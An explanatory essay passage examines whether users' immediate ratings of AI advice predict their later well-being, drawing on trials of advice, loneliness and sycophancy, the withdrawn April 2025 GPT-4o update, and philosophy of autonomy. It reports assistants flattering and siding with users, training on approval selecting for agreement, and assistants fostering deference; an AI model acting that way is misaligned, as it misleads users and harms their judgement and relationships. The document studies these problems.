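The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran a trial that was closer to Nora's situation because the participants received advice they could act on. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues recruited 2,302 UK adults to talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes (*People readily follow personal advice from AI*, 2025). Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies or interests. About 95% came back two to three weeks later to report on their well-being and whether they had followed any advice.

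In the personal advice groups, 75.6% said they had followed the advice. The stakes made little difference, since people followed even advice with serious consequences more than 60% of the time. In the control group, 59.5% reported following advice, presumably about things like which board game to buy.

Despite this, the personal advice made no measurable difference to well-being at the follow-up. People in the two groups were also equally likely to say that the advice they followed had made them feel better.

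The comparison has limits. Every participant talked to a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether personal advice is better than none. General questionnaires may also miss real benefits. Learning how to ask for a pay rise, for example, might not affect someone's sleep or mood within three weeks. The researchers also filtered out potentially harmful messages and relied on participants to report whether they had followed the advice.

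The trial does show that people's immediate feelings can be misleading, since an unpleasant conversation, such as one about a failing marriage, isn't necessarily harmful. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem felt worse than people who had talked about their hobbies. A developer who relied on those feelings would have concluded that talking about hobbies did people more good, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up.

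Participants also rated the advice immediately on qualities such as how safe, concrete and valuable it was. In Luettgau and colleagues' analysis, most of these ratings did not clearly predict who would follow the advice. People were more likely to follow advice if they had said they intended to, and if they found it surprising. These results don't show whether the ratings predicted well-being.

### Pleasant conversations and lonelier people

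*Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026) reports a 28-day experiment with a large sample of adults in France. The researchers asked half of them to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice, while the other half carried on as usual. The people who talked to AI became lonelier, less satisfied with their lives and more depressed, and they ate more dinners alone.

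Osmonbekov's (2026) *Fortune* article, *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that the study had 12,365 participants and that the group assigned to talk to AI also rated their conversations as more pleasant than the control group did. This is the most direct evidence that people can rate an assistant highly while it makes their lives worse. In their *Pre-Analysis Plan* (2026), the researchers expected pleasant conversations to go with better well-being and less pleasant ones to go with brooding over problems.

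The trial's published summary gives no effect sizes, and a trial this large can detect very small effects, so the effects it found may be very small. People rated their conversations once, on a scale from 0 to 10 at the end of the month, rather than rating each answer. The control group's ratings are hard to compare because its members presumably had personal conversations with AI only if they wanted to. Researchers also asked people to confide in AI every day, and the results may differ when people choose to do so.

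*Is a Random Human Peer Better than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* reports a smaller trial that fits the same pattern, with 296 first-semester university students. According to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), texting with a chatbot improved students' mood in the short term. But after two weeks, only those who had texted with another student were less lonely, although the chatbot had expressed more empathy than the human partners.

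### A well-being app that seemed to help

Some of the evidence is encouraging. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested Flourish, an app with a chatbot that asks users how they feel and suggests activities such as keeping a journal or paying someone a compliment. They gave the app to about half of 486 students at three US colleges and put the rest on a waiting list. After six weeks, students with the app reported positive feelings about a third of a standard deviation higher than those on the waiting list. Their loneliness had also fallen faster, and they felt a stronger sense of belonging. The app had no clear effect on depression, anxiety or stress.

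Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish, and a third owns shares in it. The students on the waiting list received nothing, so some of the benefit may have come from expecting the app to help. Most of the positive results were barely statistically significant, which is weak evidence when a study tests more than a dozen outcomes.

Still, the trial is a reason not to conclude that talking to AI is generally bad for people. Cachia and colleagues suspect that Flourish reduced loneliness partly by getting students to do things with other people. When they asked students afterwards what using the app had been like, 58% mentioned without prompting that their well-being had improved. These comments are a kind of hindsight rating, and they agreed with the questionnaires on average. But nobody compared the students' immediate ratings of the chatbot's answers with their later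 well-being.

Google DeepMind researchers Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) came closer to this in *Tailored to you*, though they did not measure general well-being. They had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day for five days. Some people's chatbots used information from earlier conversations or from a survey about the person, and others used neither. All the groups rated the chatbot as more useful and more competent as the days went by. Personalizing the chatbot made no difference to how much people regretted their decisions or what they had shared, or to how confident they were in their own abilities.

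Since everyone used a chatbot, the rising ratings might mean that it was good for people or just that they were getting used to it. But by the end of the week, people using a chatbot with no personalization, or one that remembered them, had become less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice.

### Which of these studies measured both

| Study | What people rated | What happened to them | What the comparison shows |
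|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Satisfaction, before and after the outcome | Utility and regret in a shopping task | Immediate ratings missed a large difference |
| Kirk and colleagues | Engagingness, likeability and helpfulness after each conversation | Emotional and social health after four weeks | Only helpfulness ratings agreed with well-being |
| Fréget and colleagues | Pleasantness of conversations, after 28 days | Life satisfaction, loneliness and mood | People enjoyed the conversations and fared worse |
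| Luettgau and colleagues | Several qualities of the advice, right away | Well-being after two to three weeks | Ratings served only to predict who followed the advice |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Usefulness and competence each day | Regret and self-efficacy, but not general well-being | Ratings rose with use, whatever the version |
| Cachia and colleagues | The app as a whole, in comments after six weeks | Well-being over six weeks | No test of immediate ratings |

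The French trial and the trial of warm assistants compare groups, so they don't show whether the individuals who gave the highest ratings did better than everyone else. They are also more about companionship and mood than decisions. None of these studies had the ideal design, which would be to randomly assign different advice to people with a decision like Nora's, record their ratings, and see how they were doing six months later.

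### Training on what happens later

If immediate ratings predict well-being poorly, developers could train on later outcomes instead. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI companies should offer at least one opt-in mode trained this way. The paper proposes keeping ordinary preference training for tasks like coding and summarizing. For personal advice, it proposes that developers ask users days or weeks later about things like regret and progress towards their goals.

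One example is someone who keeps asking an assistant whether a love interest's silence means anything. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer on any one evening, and the user will probably rate it well. After two months of such answers, the user may wish they had faced the truth sooner, but no single rating would have revealed the problem.

Anderson and colleagues describe three ways to make training account for longer-term outcomes, each needing more resources than the last. The first is to score each answer for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as encouraging the user to see the other person's side. Someone would first have to check that these features lead to better outcomes. The second is to train a model to predict a conversation's outcome from part of it. The third is to follow users over time and reward the conversations that led to less regret.

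The simplest difficulty is that effects on well-being can take a long time to appear. If the man who moved to another city needs a year to judge the advice, the developer may have replaced the assistant by then.

Detecting an assistant's effect on well-being also takes many people, because well-being depends on so many other things. The French researchers calculated that they needed 8,000 people to reliably detect an effect of 0.06 standard deviations. Halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed, so an effect of 0.03 would take about 32,000. These numbers are for a single comparison between a month of daily conversations and none. One answer among the hundreds that someone reads in a month will usually have a far smaller effect, and reward models are trained on thousands of comparisons between single answers.

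It is harder still to attribute a user's later well-being to an assistant's answer. Suppose Nora sends the message and is miserable a month later. This may be because of her sister, or because she has lost her job. Even if it is because of her sister, the answer was bad for Nora only if her life would have gone better without it, and a follow-up shows only how her life went with it.

In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, people who followed the advice about their personal problems improved more than people who didn't. But people who followed advice about their hobbies improved at least as much, so people who act on suggestions may simply tend to do better anyway. A developer who saw only the results for personal advice would probably have credited the advice for the improvement.

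Protecting users' privacy makes it even harder to attribute later outcomes to particular conversations. The French researchers never saw what people said to the AI, so they couldn't tell which conversations caused the harm. To learn whether the AI's advice helped Nora, a developer would have to link her conversation to what later happened in her family. Nora can agree to that, but it would also involve her sister, who hasn't been asked.

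Anderson and colleagues accept that follow-ups can be sparse, biased and intrusive, and they want developers to collect as little data as possible, with consent. They answer that companies already optimize for measures such as engagement without checking the long-term effects these can also have on people's lives. This is a good argument for measuring outcomes, but a weaker one for training on them. A developer could follow a few thousand volunteers to learn which questions, asked right after an answer, best predict how people fare later, and on which topics no question predicts this. Anderson and colleagues themselves suggest using follow-ups for evaluation first, and for training only once researchers have validated them.

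### Hindsight can be wrong too

People who know how things turned out can still judge advice badly. Suppose Nora takes the cautious advice to wait until morning and sends a kind message, but her sister has just had terrible news and replies cruelly. Nora may regret following the advice even though it was the best anyone could have given her. Bad luck like this should average out over many users, as long as it is equally common whatever the assistant recommends.

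Other errors won't average out. Nora can easily regret a message she sent, but she may never think to regret an honest argument she didn't have. If people are generally like this, training on regret would make an assistant too cautious. Memory is also selective. The colonoscopy patients in Redelmeier and Kahneman's study hardly considered the procedure's length when they looked back on it, and a user looking back on a difficult year might make the same mistake.

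An assistant can also influence the later judgement. Liang and colleagues' method protects the simulation from the chatbot's persuasion, but Nora has no such protection if she talks to the assistant every day. It could tell her throughout the month that sending the message was brave, and she might have no regrets when the developer asks. Training on her answer would then reward that persuasion.

The most basic problem is that the person who gives the hindsight rating may no longer have the same values as the person who asked for advice. A 38-year-old woman might ask whether to try for a child. If she has one, she will probably be glad because she will love that child, but if she doesn't, she may be just as glad of the life she builds instead. In either case, a high rating would show that she came to value the life she has, but not that her choice was the better one for the person she was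 when she asked.

For some decisions, though, people would later favour the same option whichever one they had chosen. A man who gives up drinking on an assistant's advice may be glad a year later, and if he had carried on, he would probably have wished he had stopped. It therefore matters much less that the experience changed him. A developer can look for this agreement by giving similar users different advice at random and later asking all of them what they wish they had done. If most of those who sent the angry message and most of those who waited wish they had waited, their answers are far better evidence about people like Nora than the click she made at midnight.

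## What training on approval selects for

Nora's rating tells a developer a little about one answer. Training on it shifts the answers everyone gets afterwards toward whatever gets better ratings. So ratings can help identify which of an assistant's current answers are good for users and still be a bad training target. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure tends to stop measuring what it used to once people make it their target.

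### Welfare plus appeal

A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose that an answer's rating R is the sum of its welfare W, which is how good it is for the user, and its appeal A, which is everything else that makes people rate it highly, such as flattery or tidy formatting:

R = W + A

Suppose also that welfare has a standard deviation of 1 and appeal has a standard deviation of 2, so answers differ twice as much in how appealing they are as in how much good they do. If one answer's rating is a point higher than another's, the expected difference in welfare is the covariance of W and R divided by the variance of R. Writing ρ for the correlation between welfare and appeal, this is

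(1² + ρ × 1 × 2) / (1² + 2² + 2 × ρ × 1 × 2) = (1 + 2ρ) / (5 + 4ρ)

If welfare and appeal are uncorrelated, the result is 1/5, so each extra rating point raises expected welfare by 0.2 points and expected appeal by 0.8. If their correlation is −0.6, because the answers people enjoy tend to be worse for them, the result is −0.2/2.6, or about −0.08. Each extra rating point then lowers expected welfare by 0.08 points and raises expected appeal by 1.08. The result is negative when the correlation is below −0.5.

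Selection makes these small numbers larger. Suppose a developer generates 100 answers and keeps the one with the highest rating. If welfare and appeal follow bell curves and are uncorrelated, that answer is on average 1.1 points better for the user than a typical one and 4.5 points more appealing. Choosing the answer with the highest welfare would give the user an average gain of 2.5 points. If welfare and appeal have a correlation of −0.6, the highest-rated answer is on average 0.3 points worse for the user than a typical one.

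Training can also move an assistant from the first situation to the second. Suppose a developer changes the answer to Nora in three steps. Writing it more clearly adds 1 point of welfare and 1 of appeal. Asking how she would like things to be by Christmas adds 1 point of welfare and no appeal. Telling her that she is right to send the message adds 3 points of appeal but removes 1 of welfare. The rating rises from 0 to 2, then 3, then 5, while welfare rises from 0 to 1, then 2, then falls to 1. After the second step, a developer who compared the two would have concluded that ratings were an excellent guide to welfare. But training continues as long as something raises the score, and once the answer is clear and thoughtful, agreeing with Nora may be the easiest way left to raise it.

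The model's numbers are invented, and the real correlation surely differs between topics such as recipes and family quarrels. The relationship may not be linear, especially at the unusually high ratings that training aims for. Developers also reward other things, such as accuracy, and limit how far training can change the assistant, so training may stop before it produces flattery. The model leaves out how one answer affects the user's ratings of later ones. It also assigns no value to the pleasure a user gets from reading a comforting answer, which is hard to defend.

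### GPT-4o in April 2025

Researchers had described the problem well before it made headlines. In 2023, a team led by Anthropic tested five assistants and found sycophancy in all of them. In existing comparison data, the team also found that raters were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. Raters sometimes preferred a persuasive sycophantic answer to a correct one. Those models are long out of date, and the early research mostly looked at whether assistants agreed with explicit claims. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) explains that the standard example was a user who says that Nice is the capital of France. Nobody can look up whether Nora is right to be angry, as they could with that claim.

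The update to GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 is the best-known case of sycophancy in a product. OpenAI trained the model on several reward signals, including whether answers were correct, safe and helpful and whether users liked them. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, made better use of memory from earlier conversations, and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it individually. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

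If thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are a weak signal of users' welfare, they give the developer more information. But adding them to the training reward also gives the model a new way to raise its total score, so a stronger signal in that reward counts for less than it did before.

Before the release, the model did well on standard sets of test questions, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but several were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discouraged sycophancy, but none of its pre-release checks tested for it. The company had to choose between the users' reactions and the testers' doubts. It released the model because users liked it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

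The trial with users could hardly have revealed the problem, because it measured the same kind of approval that had helped to train the model: thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. In terms of the simple model, OpenAI had trained for a higher R and then confirmed that R was higher. The testers' doubts were more useful because they came from a source other than user approval.

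OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25, and watched how people used it over the weekend. By Sunday, it had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday, it began returning users to an earlier version of GPT-4o. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. A few days later, it also promised to block future releases over problems with a model's behaviour even when trials with users looked good.

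The episode doesn't show how much the thumbs data contributed to the shift. OpenAI said only that the data had "likely" amplified it, and published no comparison with a model trained without them. Memory may also have contributed. The episode does show that a large developer with several kinds of tests and a stated policy against flattery could see high approval and release a model that it regretted three days later.

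### How often assistants take the user's side

Cheng and colleagues set out to measure how often assistants affirm what their users do. They tested 11 models from 2025 or earlier, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, and open models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen. They gave the models three sets of prompts:

- 3,027 general requests for personal advice, with answers from people for comparison;
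- 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, all of which the community had decided against the poster;
- 6,560 statements describing things that might harm the user or someone else, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

The best-known result is that the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". The figure is a gap in percentage points, not a relative increase such as from 39% to 58%. On the general requests, people affirmed the user in 39.1% of the answers that took a clear position. The preprint, which Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) released under the same title, lists rates between 77% and 94% for the individual models. Their average is about 87%, which is 48 points above the human rate and more than twice as high. On the Reddit posts, the models' rate was 51% and the human rate was 0% by design, so a relative increase can't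 be calculated. Stanford University (2026) describes the 49 as an average over these two sets. The paper doesn't explain how it was calculated, but the midpoint of 48 and 51 is close to 49.

The rates leave out answers that were neutral or affirmed the user only by implication, which made up most of the answers from both models and people. Across all answers to the general requests, GPT-4o explicitly affirmed the user in about 19% and people in about 12%. They differed more in criticism, with people explicitly disapproving in 19% of their answers and GPT-4o in 2%. The people were popular Reddit commenters and professional advice columnists, who may be blunter than a friend.

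The 51% on the Reddit posts is harder to interpret, because the models had to pick one of two verdicts and choosing at random would also have cleared about half of the posters. But some of the models' reasoning looks like flattery. When one poster had found no bins in a park and left bags of trash hanging on a tree, GPT-4o praised the intention to clean up. On the statements about harmful actions, the models' average rate was 47%, ranging from 22% for Qwen to 71% for DeepSeek.

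### What agreement does to a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues tested how such answers affect people in three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of four conflicts in which Reddit users had blamed the person asking. In one conflict, a man tells his parents at his brother's Christmas gathering that his wife is pregnant, three weeks after his brother's wife had a miscarriage. Each participant read an answer saying either that they were in the right or that they were in the wrong. They then wrote a message to the other person and rated, from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to make amends by apologizing, improving the situation or changing their behaviour.

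In the third experiment, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the participant's actions either as reasonable and justified or as unreasonable and unjustified. The table gives the difference that agreement made on the seven-point scales:

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to make amends |
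|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or a neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, with the answer labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, discussed in a live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own conflicts, but one short conversation still reduced willingness to make amends by about 10%. When the conflicts were imagined, 75% of participants apologized or admitted fault in their messages after a disapproving answer, compared with 50% after an approving one.

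People nevertheless rated the approving answers 9 to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the model more and, in the first and third experiments, were 13% more willing to use it again. Few seemed to notice that it was taking their side. In their comments, about 7% of those it agreed with described the model as objective or unbiased, compared with 8% of those it criticized.

A 9% lead in the ratings is small compared with the effect on people's judgement, but it can be enough for training to favour agreement.

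The experiments compared approval only with disapproval, which is a weakness in applying them to Nora. They had no neutral condition because the researchers found that people often took neutral answers as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from the critical answers making people more apologetic. It is also unclear whether the more apologetic people were better off. Most outsiders thought the person in the imagined conflicts should apologize, but nobody judged who was at fault in the real ones, and someone who always gives way might benefit from hearing that they did nothing wrong. The researchers measured intentions right after the conversation and didn't check later whether anyone had made peace.

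### Why most people chose the agreeable assistant

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) included the missing neutral condition. The sycophantic assistant affirmed users' views, and the neutral one offered several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. Some experiments added a challenging assistant that questioned users' reasoning. All three assistants used the same GPT-4o model and the same instructions about tone. The five studies had 3,075 participants in total.

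In the last study, 500 people briefly discussed a personal situation with each of the three assistants, without knowing which was which, and picked the one they most wanted to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic assistant, compared with the third expected by chance. The people who chose it were more likely than the others to say it understood them best, and more likely than those who chose the challenging one to say it was the easiest to talk to. They were no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging assistant were more likely to praise its objectivity.

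So the choice was a fairly accurate report of what people liked, but it didn't mean that they had found the advice more useful.

The longest study followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those with an assistant had twelve conversations with it about personal matters. The researchers chose topics in which the user was often considering something unwise, like neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone. People with the sycophantic assistant felt more understood and better after the conversations than people with the neutral one. At the end of the study, they were less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with other people. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that friends and family seemed less understanding to users when compared with an assistant that always made them feel understood. The data fit this explanation but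 can't prove it.

This is a small difference on one of many measures, and the groups did not differ in general mood. But the study suggests that developers may not be able to fix ratings by asking a better question. In the trial of warm and cold assistants, ratings of helpfulness agreed with later well-being, while ratings of engagingness did not. In this study, people also rated conversations with the sycophantic assistant as more helpful, so agreement apparently inflates ratings of helpfulness even if a warm manner does not.

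The neutral condition also makes the results on quarrels look less alarming. In a further experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that one conversation with the sycophantic assistant did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with the neutral assistant. Cheng and colleagues measured something slightly different, since people can refuse to apologize without blaming anyone, but the finding still suggests that part of their effect came from the disapproving answers.

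Braden Hall and William Hart published an experiment on chatbot validation and challenge in *Computers in Human Behavior* in 2026. Lee (2026) describes it in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*. Each of the 438 participants chose a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with a chatbot that validated their thinking, one that challenged it, or a popular model with no special instructions. People liked the validating chatbot more, enjoyed it more and were keener to use it again. Those with the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more, wrote longer replies and explained their thinking in more depth.

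The ordinary chatbot affected people's enjoyment and how hard they thought in much the same way as the validating one. This would be expected if training on approval had already pushed it towards agreement, although the experiment can't show how it got that way. The tendency isn't hard to reduce. Lee also reports that in simulations at Georgia Tech, a single instruction not to simply agree cut the number of replies that went along with a user's delusions by 73.8%. It is less clear whether people would keep using an assistant with that instruction.

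People do object to some flattery. The University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* describes a study in which participants became sceptical of a chatbot that changed its opinion to match theirs and also complimented them heavily. Without the compliments, they noticed the change of opinion much less, and many found the chatbot more authentic for it. Thumbs-down ratings from annoyed users could therefore train away the compliments but leave the agreement, making the assistant seem more honest to users without making it so.

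### Comfort is good for people too

One objection is that feeling understood is worth having. People go to friends for comfort as well as information, and they don't usually see a friend's sympathy as a trick to win approval. In another of Ibrahim and colleagues' studies, people rated the sycophantic assistant higher than the neutral one for emotional support and for recognizing their strengths, and about the same for practical advice. If the sycophantic assistant offers more comfort and equally good advice, users seem to have little reason to want the neutral one.

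The reply also seriously weakens the simple model. With a correlation of −0.6, an extra rating point brought 1.08 points of appeal and reduced welfare by 0.08 points. If just over 7% of that appeal is comfort that is itself good for the user, the extra rating point leaves the user better off. With a correlation of −0.9, the share would have to be about 36%. An argument against flattery therefore has to weigh its harm against the comfort it gives, as well as show that people like it and that it does harm.

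The comfort doesn't seem to last very long. After three weeks of pleasant conversations, people who used the sycophantic assistant were in no better general mood than the others. UBC News reports that in the trial with first-semester students, two weeks with a supportive chatbot reduced loneliness no more than writing a one-sentence journal entry each day.

Often, though, comfort doesn't conflict with anything else that is good for the user. If a man tells an assistant that his dog died this morning, there is no plan for it to approve or quarrel for it to make worse, and sympathy may be the best thing it can offer. Comfort conflicts with other goods mainly when the assistant gives it by approving of something the user has done or is about to do, especially if the user might be wrong and someone else is involved. Cheng and colleagues studied these situations, and Ibrahim and colleagues found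 that the sycophantic assistant gave more self-focused advice than the other two. Over time, comfort from an assistant may also weaken friendships, if people begin to find their friends hard work by comparison, but the only evidence for this so far is one small effect over three weeks.

An assistant can be kind to someone who is in the wrong without agreeing with them. In the first experiment by Cheng and colleagues, how right people thought they were and how willing they were to make amends depended on whether the assistant sided with them. A warm and friendly tone had no significant effect on either. An assistant could therefore tell Nora that her anger makes sense and still advise her to wait until morning, as the cautious answer did.

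Ratings may not reward kind disagreement, though. In the live chats about real conflicts, the researchers told both versions of the model to be polite, respectful and empathic, and participants still rated the one that took their side higher. A developer who wants an assistant to disagree kindly will probably have to reward that separately, with enough weight that user ratings don't cancel it out.

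## Autonomy and the ratings people give after deferring

Suppose Nora has spent a year asking an AI assistant about every quarrel in her family, and she no longer thinks its answers over. When it gives her advice about her sister, she follows it and gives it a thumbs up because she trusts the assistant. The advice may be good, but her rating isn't independent evidence of that, because she would have approved of the opposite advice too.

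Deference of this kind raises ratings but makes them weaker evidence that an answer is good. In an earlier example, users approved of 80% of good answers and 40% of bad ones, so a thumbs up raised the probability that an answer was good from 50% to 67%. If half of those users had approved of everything and the rest had rated as before, the approval rate would have risen from 60% to 80%, but a thumbs up would have raised the probability only to 56%.

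Nora's approval may also not be her own judgement. Philosophers treat this as a problem of autonomy, which means governing one's life by one's own judgements and values. They disagree about what makes a judgement someone's own.

### What makes approval a person's own

Harry Frankfurt's answer starts from the fact that people have desires about their desires. One addict may want a drug but wish that this desire didn't move him, while another is content to want it. On Frankfurt's view, only the second addict acts on a desire that is truly his. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) adds that Frankfurt requires people to endorse the desire wholeheartedly. Gerald Dworkin defended a similar view, but he also required that nobody had manipulated the person's reflection.

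If endorsement is what matters, Nora's thumbs up is her own judgement when she accepts the motive behind it. She may have clicked because she wanted somebody to take her side. The rating is hers if she is happy for that wish to decide what she approves of, but if she would be embarrassed to find that it had, the rating is more like the first addict's dose. Dworkin also thought of autonomy as a feature of people rather than of particular acts. If he was right, a developer can learn little about Nora's autonomy from a single click and would have to look at how she uses the assistant over months.

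But Nora's endorsement can come from the same source as her desire. If the assistant has told her all year that relying on it is healthy, she may approve of relying on it for that reason. One could ask whether she endorses her endorsement, but the same doubt would apply to her answer.

John Christman therefore looks at how a desire came about. Roughly, he thinks a desire is a person's own if they wouldn't reject the process that produced it after considering that process with a clear head. Nora trusts the assistant because its answers have pleased her. Suppose she learned that developers had trained it partly on approval, which tends to produce sycophancy. By Christman's test, her thumbs up would be her own judgement if she still accepted the way she came to trust the assistant, but not if she felt tricked, even if she had been content until then.

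This handles some manipulation that endorsement misses, but Garnett (2023), in *Ghost-Written Lives*, points out that people can learn to defer through the same upbringing and education that give them all their other values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) describes the related difficulty of explaining which influences spoil a person's reasoning without already assuming which reasoning is autonomous.

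Other philosophers think that autonomy depends partly on a person's relations with others. Marina Oshana holds that people who live under someone else's command lack autonomy, even if they accepted it willingly. On her view, Nora's rating would be her own only if she could easily ignore the assistant and had other people to ask. Paul Benson and others stress self-respect and self-trust, which other people can destroy. They would care whether Nora trusted her own impression of her sister enough to disagree with the assistant.

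In *Reply to Benson, Christman, Rocha, and Stoljar*, Westlund connects autonomy with being answerable for one's motives, and doubts that it means obeying a "true" self. She argues in her dissertation, *Selflessness and Responsibility for Self* (2001), that extreme deference undermines this answerability. On her view, a good test of Nora's thumbs up would be whether Nora was willing and able to defend the advice to her brother with a better reason than that it came from the assistant.

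Critics object that if autonomy requires certain social conditions, some ways of life that people knowingly choose, such as a nun's vow of obedience, can't count as autonomous. Khader (2020) reports that feminist philosophers have different intuitions even about the central cases. Some think a woman who reflectively endorses being a submissive wife can be autonomous, while others reject any account that allows it.

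These accounts are mostly about whether people's goals and judgements are their own. The philosopher Carina Prunkl calls this authenticity, and distinguishes it from agency, the capacity to pursue goals and influence the world. An assistant can increase one while reducing the other. If it drafts a devastating message for Nora to send her sister, Nora is better able to get a reaction. But if the message complains about things that never bothered Nora, it isn't authentic.

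Her thumbs up might just mean that the draft is well written. It is an authentic judgement only if she approves of the draft because it expresses what she means. To have agency, she must also have been able to judge otherwise and act on that judgement, such as by asking for a different draft or writing her own.

### A part of welfare or a claim on others

In *The Value of Autonomy and Autonomy of the Will*, Darwall (2006) distinguishes two reasons to care about autonomy. It may benefit people, or they may have a claim on others to respect it. A rating has to track whether the person benefited in the first case, and whether their claim was respected in the second.

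John Stuart Mill thought autonomy was part of well-being, so a life goes better partly because the person runs it. Suppose that in one conversation the assistant tells Nora not to send the message to her sister, and she obeys. In another, it asks her questions until she decides for herself not to send it. The message goes unsent either way, but on Mill's view the second conversation is better for Nora. Her ratings are a good signal of her welfare only if they reflect this, and they may well not, because being told what to do is quicker. A hedonist like Bentham would count the difference only if it affected how she felt.

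If autonomy is a benefit, other benefits can outweigh it. If an order saved Nora's relationship with her sister, that might be worth a small loss of autonomy.

A claim to autonomy works differently. Darwall gives the example of parents who want their daughter to eat broccoli. When she is small, they can insist on it for her own good. When she comes home in middle age, it would be wrong to keep pressing her, even if the broccoli would do her more good than the pressure did harm. It would be wrong mainly because it fails to respect her authority to make her own choices, not because her parents are likely to be mistaken about her welfare.

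If Nora has a claim of this sort, the developer needs her permission, and evidence that an answer benefited her is not permission. A thumbs up is a poor way to give permission, since she clicks after the answer has influenced her. Other users can't give permission for her either. If 900 of 1,000 users are glad to have the assistant decide for them, their benefit might outweigh the harm to the other 100, but those 100 still haven't agreed to let the assistant decide for them.

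Darwall suspects that claims also explain why many theorists began to base their theories on preferences instead of pleasure. They may have felt that people deserve a kind of vote on matters that concern them, not that preferences reveal what is good for people. Someone could defend using ratings in the same way. A developer would then have a reason to count Nora's click even if it were poor evidence of her welfare. But her thumbs up was a vote on a single answer, and she may not have meant to vote for an assistant that makes decisions for her.

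### 1.5 million conversations with Claude

Sharma and colleagues tried to measure how often an assistant might undermine its users' autonomy. They examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, AI models read the conversations, and the researchers saw only summaries of groups of similar ones. A small model removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the rest on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe.

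They consider people disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentic, or their actions don't fit their values. This is broader than most accounts of autonomy, because a person whose values are entirely her own can still be wrong about the facts. Transcripts rarely reveal a user's real values, so the study mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. Anthropic gives these approximate rates in its summary:

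| Kind of potential | What a severe case looks like | Moderate cases | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The assistant confirms a delusion or makes up information | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | The user systematically hands moral judgements over to the assistant | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user hands over many decisions, in different areas of life | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

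Each kind of severe case therefore occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Software development made up about 40% of use and had very little potential of any kind, but about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential. That 8% is a better guide to Nora's situation than the overall rate.

In the cases of value judgement distortion, users kept asking questions like "am I wrong" and "does he love me". Claude would call a partner toxic or narcissistic without asking what the user wanted from a relationship. In the cases of action distortion, it often wrote complete messages for users to send. Users asked for these judgements and messages, usually without Claude pushing them to, and rarely objected to what they got. Anthropic describes them as "voluntarily ceding" their agency.

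The study also tracked four things that might make disempowerment more likely: users treating the assistant as an authority, being attached to it, depending on it, and being vulnerable. The more severe these were, the more often a conversation had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. About 1 in 300 conversations showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis.

These numbers are rough. The larger model's ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient test when there are only four levels. A model that rated every conversation "mild" would pass on all but the severe cases. The study also covers only one company's assistant and rates each conversation separately, so if Nora asked about her sister in a new conversation every evening, each one might look harmless.

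### Approval before and after regret

Sharma and colleagues took ratings from a separate sample of 563,612 interactions that users had given a thumbs up or thumbs down between October 2024 and November 2025. Overall, 79.8% got a thumbs up. For all three kinds, interactions with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs up more often than this average. The pattern was consistent across subject areas, so it can't be explained only by people rating personal conversations more generously than coding.

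The researchers also looked for signs that disempowerment had actually happened. In the 1.5 million conversations, they found signs that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% (about 1 in 2,100) and had acted against their own values in 0.018% (about 1 in 5,600). They found no sign that anyone had judged against their values. The rated sample contained cases of all three.

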